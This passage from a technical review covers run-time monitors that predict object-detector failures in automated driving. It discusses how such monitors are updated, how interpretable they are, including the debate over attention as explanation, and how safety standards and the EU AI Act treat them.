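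For vehicles, Yoo and colleagues fitted the weights on altered images from nine datasets and tested them on unaltered images from a tenth, using the same detector for both. The typical error, averaged over four detectors and two ways of altering the images, was 4.6 percentage points of mAP, compared with 9.3 points for an estimate from the boxes' average confidence. For pedestrians, the errors were 3.6 and 6.0 points.

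A few hand-designed features can transfer to an unfamiliar dataset when the training data are varied, although the estimates apply to sets of 250 images rather than single frames.

More variety in the training images was not always better; the variety has to resemble the conditions the car will meet. One set used colour changes, rotations and similar alterations. The other used noise, blur, snow and fog at five strengths, and covered a wider range of detector performance. The average error for vehicles was 3.5 points with the first set and 5.7 with the second, and for pedestrians it was 2.9 and 4.3. Yoo and colleagues consider the second set more realistic, but the test images had no added distortion, so heavily degraded training images may have made the fitted line less accurate for ordinary conditions.

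Simple features can also become unreliable when conditions change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that average confidence, one of the simplest features, tends to overestimate a radar detector's performance under dataset shift. The overestimate was related to how much the mix of predicted classes had changed. A monitor that relies on confidence could therefore indicate less risk as the detector gets worse.

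Explicit rules for detecting errors may also help in bad weather. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) reports that such rules reduced detectors' loss of precision on simulated aerial images with unfamiliar weather. Precision measures false positives, so this doesn't show whether the rules would find missed objects.

### Updating the monitor

No training set covers everything, so a carmaker could keep adding the cases its monitor gets wrong. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, automate this in a driving simulator. They train a first monitor, find the simulated situations it gets wrong, and search for new scenarios that expose similar errors, avoiding those already sampled heavily. They then retrain the monitor on the enlarged training set and repeat until the simulation budget runs out.

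EvoEye predicts collisions rather than detector failures. It receives the messages that pass between the perception, prediction, planning and control programs of Baidu's Apollo driving system, and estimates the risk of a crash within a set time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best competing monitor in the highway scenario, and 29.8 points more in the city scenario. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it in the city.

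Choosing new scenarios based on the monitor's errors had a smaller but still useful advantage. On dangerous situations the monitor had previously missed, this method raised the F1 score by up to 13.2 points more than choosing scenarios at random or searching only for crashes, with the same simulation budget.

Labels for updating a failure monitor would be harder to get on real roads than in a simulator, which records every crash, because nobody marks the pedestrians that the detector misses. Cheng and colleagues also update their monitor in simulation, between versions, not while the car drives. A fleet could instead send back recordings in which tracking or a second camera suggests a miss, and people could label those. The training set would still lack misses that neither method detects.

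Becker and colleagues point out that retraining a detector changes the behaviour their monitor has to predict, so they would have to measure that behaviour again. They repeated their procedure successfully with two other YOLO detectors, but trained a new monitor for each. Any monitor that uses activations has the same problem, whether it pools them or learns from whole maps. The overlap between two boxes, by contrast, means the same thing for every detector. A monitor built on overlaps and box counts might therefore need only a new threshold after an update, though changes in the detector's confidence scores or typical mistakes could still make it less reliable.

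## Which monitors people can understand and check

When a monitor raises an alarm, an engineer may want to know which object the detector missed and why. A safety assessor wants evidence that the monitor will work on the road. Papers on failure monitors use "interpretable" for at least three properties, which help with different parts of these needs.

- The inputs can have a plain meaning, such as the number of boxes. An engineer can then check them for a given frame and notice when one is wrong.
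- The verdict can be traceable to a reason, as when a box that flickers breaks a written rule. This helps to find the cause.
- Someone can add an explanation afterwards, such as a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the output.

Added explanations are the riskiest of these. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful can lead an engineer to investigate the wrong cause.

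A monitor's ability to locate missed objects is separate from how easy it is to understand. The second network by Yang and colleagues draws a box around each car it predicts the detector will miss, but its output doesn't show why. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a frame has fewer than two boxes is easy to understand, but it doesn't show where a missed object is.

### What the random forest relies on

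The inputs to the tracking and stereo monitor by Ramanagopal and colleagues all have plain meanings. In the temporal method, the random forest relies most on the median overlap and confidence of other tracks around the suspected miss, followed by the position and size of the suspected miss. In the stereo method, it relies most on the overlaps, position and size. The exact importance of each input varies between detectors.

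It makes sense that the overlaps matter, because they help expose duplicate tracks. The low importance of track length is more surprising, since a car tracked for 50 frames seems more likely to be real than one tracked for two. However, when two features carry similar information, a forest can use either, which lowers the importance of both, so track length may still be informative.

The forest's reliance on position may be a weakness, because it has learned where in the image missed cars tend to appear, and that depends on the camera's height and angle. Moving the camera from a car to the roof of a truck could make the monitor less reliable. An engineer can see this risk in the list of features and test for it, which is much harder with features that a network learned.

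Feature importances are averages over many cases, so they don't explain an individual alarm. They also don't show whether a high overlap raises or lowers the score. An engineer can read the inputs but can't practically trace a verdict, because that would mean following the suspected miss through all 30 trees. If each tree applied ten tests, that would be 300 comparisons, many of them on the same features with different thresholds.

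### Maps of error-prone places

Ramanagopal and colleagues also used their alarms to map where the detector fails. They divided the test routes into small regions and calculated the average number of suspected misses per frame in each. In Oxford, several intersections had about twice the rate of others that looked similar. On KITTI, they also used distance measurements from the car's sensors to place each suspected miss in a particular lane.

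A test team could use such a map to decide where to drive next and which recordings to label. The map doesn't identify the cause, but the team could compare it with the time of day and the direction of travel. Ramanagopal and colleagues suggest this comparison might expose problems with low sun or tree-lined streets.

The maps count misses per frame rather than per car, so heavier traffic alone can raise a location's miss rate. If the detector misses 10% of cars everywhere, an intersection with ten cars in view averages one miss per frame, and one with five cars averages half a miss. The maps would also make a place look safe if the detector never found any cars there, because the tracker would have nothing to follow.

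The Oxford map also doesn't depend on hand-designed features, because any frame-level monitor could produce such a map if the car recorded its position at each alarm. Only the lane-level map requires a monitor that locates individual objects.

### Readable rules and unreadable statistics

Alarms are easiest to trace when they come from written rules, such as the model assertions and temporal logic described earlier. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) proposes another rule-based monitor, which collects all the values considered legal and flags any detection with a value outside that set. For example, if every labeled pedestrian is between 20 and 300 pixels tall, a detected pedestrian 600 pixels tall triggers an alarm, and the engineer can see which limit the box exceeded.

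The paper applies the same idea to tracking. An ordinary tracker links only boxes of the same class, which assumes that the detector got the class right. The monitor's tracker ignores the class, so it can keep following an object that the detector labels a pedestrian in one frame and a bicycle in the next.

Pooled activation statistics are much harder to interpret, even though their formulas are just as simple. Suppose the maximum of channel 212 in TRIM's middle block jumps from 2.1 to 5.8 just before an alarm. An engineer can recompute that number to confirm that the software works correctly. But to know what the jump means, the engineer would first have to find out what channel 212 responds to, which may be several unrelated patterns. The temporal network also combines this number with thousands of others.

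### What LFA's attention weights reveal

Keser and Knoll present LFA as interpretable because its attention weights indicate how much each backbone stage matters. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, the second stage has a weight of 0.50, and the third and fourth share most of the remaining weight. On BDD, the third stage has a weight of 0.67. The first stage has almost no weight on either dataset, so an engineer might try leaving it out.

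Even if these weights are accurate, they identify only a stage, not an object or a cause. LFA discards location information before that step, so the weights can't locate a missed cyclist. They are an explanation added afterwards, which Keser and Knoll call "post-hoc".

Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. The dispute began with text classifiers, in which attention gives each word a weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared these weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, and how much it changes when the word is removed. For film reviews, the weights' agreement with the first measure averaged about 0.37 and with the second about 0.30, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

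Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would produce the same output. In one negative review, the classifier put most weight on "waste". When they moved that weight to "was", the predicted score stayed at 0.01. Because the score was the same with the weight on either word, it is hard to argue that the weight on "waste" was the reason for the verdict.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this experiment changes the weights of a finished network separately for each review. In training, the weights and the rest of the network develop together, so swapping in other weights tests a model that nobody trained. They also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They propose tests for each model instead of a general verdict.

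The simplest test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the model. On one set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, which led Wiegreffe and Pinter to conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Attention did matter for recognizing diabetes patients from hospital records, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Comparing LFA with the version that averages the four stages is nearly the same test. The averaging version's AUROC is only slightly lower, and the F1 scores are almost identical (0.6997 and 0.6998), so LFA's attention is a borderline case by this test.

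Another of their tests is to retrain the model from different random starting points and check whether the weights stay similar. The weights varied a lot in some of the text models. Keser and Knoll report only one set of weights for each dataset, so we don't know whether the second stage would again have the largest weight on KITTI if LFA were retrained. LFA is small enough that retraining it several times would take little compute.

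Stable attention weights could still be misleading. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models, points out that attention weights describe how a network routes information but don't directly measure what it uses. The network multiplies each weight by a vector, so a stage with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1 contributes less than one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5. Each stage of the backbone also processes the output of the one before, so a high weight on the third stage may reflect something the second stage had already extracted. Retraining a monitor without a given layer, as in the TRIM experiments, measures that layer's contribution more directly.

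Later work has not ended the dispute. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention helps people understand a model and concluded that it can't serve as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the debate and cites research finding that the answer depends on the task. The original experiments used text models, so they don't settle the question for LFA, but they are a good reason to test its weights further before accepting them as an explanation.

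### Turning explanations into alarms

A heatmap can at least point to a place in the image. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses heatmaps to predict the failures of a network that steers a simulated car. It measures how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle, and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image to make it steadier. The heatmap concentrates on the edges of the lane in normal driving, but some of it often spreads to the background before a failure.

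ThirdEye reduces each heatmap to one number, for example its average intensity or its change since the previous frame, and raises a warning when the number is unusual for normal driving. It predicted up to 98% of more than 350 simulated failures, as much as three seconds ahead.

This would be harder with an object detector. A steering network always outputs an angle to explain, but a detector that misses a pedestrian may not output a box for them, which leaves nothing to draw a heatmap for. An engineer could instead draw a heatmap for the monitor's failure score, which exists for every frame. It might highlight the missed pedestrian, or it might highlight a crowd or a dark corner that the monitor has learned to associate with failure.

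### Checking a detection for heads and wheels

Another approach is to make a learned network work with concepts that people already use. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (2023), use a concept bottleneck model, a network that must first predict named concepts and can classify an object only from those predictions. Their monitor checks each of the detector's boxes:

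1. Cut the box out of the image and resize it.
2. Apply a trainable filter that keeps edges and removes most of the effect of colour and lighting.
3. Have a ResNet-18 score the crop for ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and license plate for cars.
4. Have a small network predict the class from these ten scores alone, and raise an alarm if it disagrees with the detector.

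Suppose the detector labels a rubbish bin as a person. If the scores for head, arm and leg are all below 0.1, the monitor rejects the label, and an engineer can see that it found no body parts. The engineer can also raise the "head" score by hand and see whether the verdict changes. This makes the verdict partly traceable, although the steps before and after the ten scores are still neural networks.

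The filter made the monitor much more robust. On images with artificial fog, the model recognized people with 84.7% accuracy with the filter and 34.6% without it. On clear images, the filter reduced accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

The results for finding false positives are mixed. In the table, "fine-tuned" means the team trained the monitor further on the detector's boxes from 3,731 KITTI images, with each box labeled as a false positive or not.

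| Images and detector | Class | Version | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of false positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOv5 | Pedestrian | Original | 31% | 4% |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | Car | Original | 44% | 12% |
| KITTI, SqueezeDet | Pedestrian | Original | 83% | 1% |
| KITTI, SqueezeDet | Pedestrian | Fine-tuned | 72% | 95% |
| KITTI, SqueezeDet | Car | Original | 96% | 7% |
| KITTI, SqueezeDet | Car | Fine-tuned | 81% | 56% |

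The original version of the monitor catches very few false positives. On COCO, Keser and colleagues examined more than 50 boxes that touched no labeled object and that the monitor had not flagged. They found that most counted as false positives because labels were missing or inaccurate, so the monitor may be better than its COCO scores indicate. It also struggles with badly placed boxes, because a crop that shows half a person could come from a poor box or from a correct box around someone half hidden by a tree.

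Fine-tuning makes the monitor much better at finding errors, but it may make the explanations less trustworthy. The new labels record only whether a box is a false positive, not which parts are visible. Unless something constrains the concept scores, the output called "leg" can drift towards whatever pattern best predicts SqueezeDet's mistakes. The paper reports concept accuracy of between 90% and 95% before fine-tuning, but does not report it afterwards.

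Someone also has to choose the concepts, which are parts that define each class, and label them in thousands of images. The team could reuse an existing collection of labeled parts, but a new class such as "animal" would need a new list. Fixed lists can also fail on unusual cases. A wheelchair user has visible wheels and perhaps no visible legs, and a distant pedestrian has no recognizable hands. If the monitor rejects such a detection and the car discards the box, the car misses a person the detector had found. With the fine-tuned version, 28% of pedestrian alarms were for correct boxes.

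Most importantly for this comparison, the monitor checks only boxes that exist. Keser and colleagues leave missed objects to future work.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) uses physics instead of named parts. It computes the radar reflections that a vehicle with the predicted position, size and heading should produce, and compares them with the real reflections using the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far the points of one set would have to move to form the other. If the expected points lie at 10 and 11 metres and the measured ones at 12 and 13, each has to move 2 metres. An engineer can understand that number without a list of concepts, but this method also needs an existing detection to check.

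### Rules about driving conditions

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) present a monitor that learns readable rules about the conditions in which a detector fails. Its inputs include the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and the image contrast. The monitor groups similar conditions around a typical example, called a prototype, and learns whether the detector tends to be reliable in each group. One prototype is a clear day on a city street with a contrast of 0.67, for which the rule predicts no error.

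The rules are fuzzy, meaning that a frame can belong to a group to some degree:

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖**o** − **p**‖² / σ²)

Here **o** describes the current conditions, **p** is the prototype and σ is the spread of the group. If contrast were the only condition and σ were 0.1, an image with a contrast of 0.67 would have a membership of 1, one with 0.57 would have 0.5, and one with 0.37 would have 0.1.

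Each group also provides evidence for an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. If the detector makes an error in 20 of the 400 frames in a group, its error rate there is 5%, with a 95% margin of about 2 percentage points. The margin would be wider if many frames came from the same drive, because the detector tends to fail on neighbouring frames together. Salvi and colleagues report that, on their driving data, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available.

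This is probably the most useful of these methods for deciding where a car may drive itself. It is less useful for finding a particular failure, because two frames from the same dark street have nearly the same inputs even if the detector misses a pedestrian in only one of them. The monitor also needs information about the conditions, and Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based estimators couldn't reliably recognize fog.

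### What standards and the law require

In their 2024 review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues argue that developers need transparency to debug a system and regulators need it to audit and certify one. Keser and colleagues write that current standards and legislation already demand interpretability, but the 2024 review found no standard that explicitly addressed data-driven AI in automated driving.

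ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, was not written for AI systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires numerical acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard but doesn't define them for AI functions.

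Assessors need measured error rates to tell whether a monitor meets a numerical target, even if the monitor is readable. The rules by Kang and colleagues are easy to understand, but their missed-alarm rate is unknown, whereas the opaque TRIM has known error rates for 150 test scenes. An assessor should then ask whether those rates will hold elsewhere, and readability helps more with that question. For example, the forest depends on image position, which is a reason to repeat the tests after moving the camera.

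ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, was still in development when the review appeared. Keser and Knoll write that both it and the EU AI Act explicitly call for run-time monitoring. But a monitor could meet a requirement for run-time monitoring even if people can't understand how it works.

The AI Act's rules on transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems also apply only indirectly to cars covered by EU type-approval law, under which authorities approve a vehicle model for sale. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission has to take those rules into account when it writes type-approval requirements for AI safety components. A carmaker's specific duties would therefore come from the type-approval rules.
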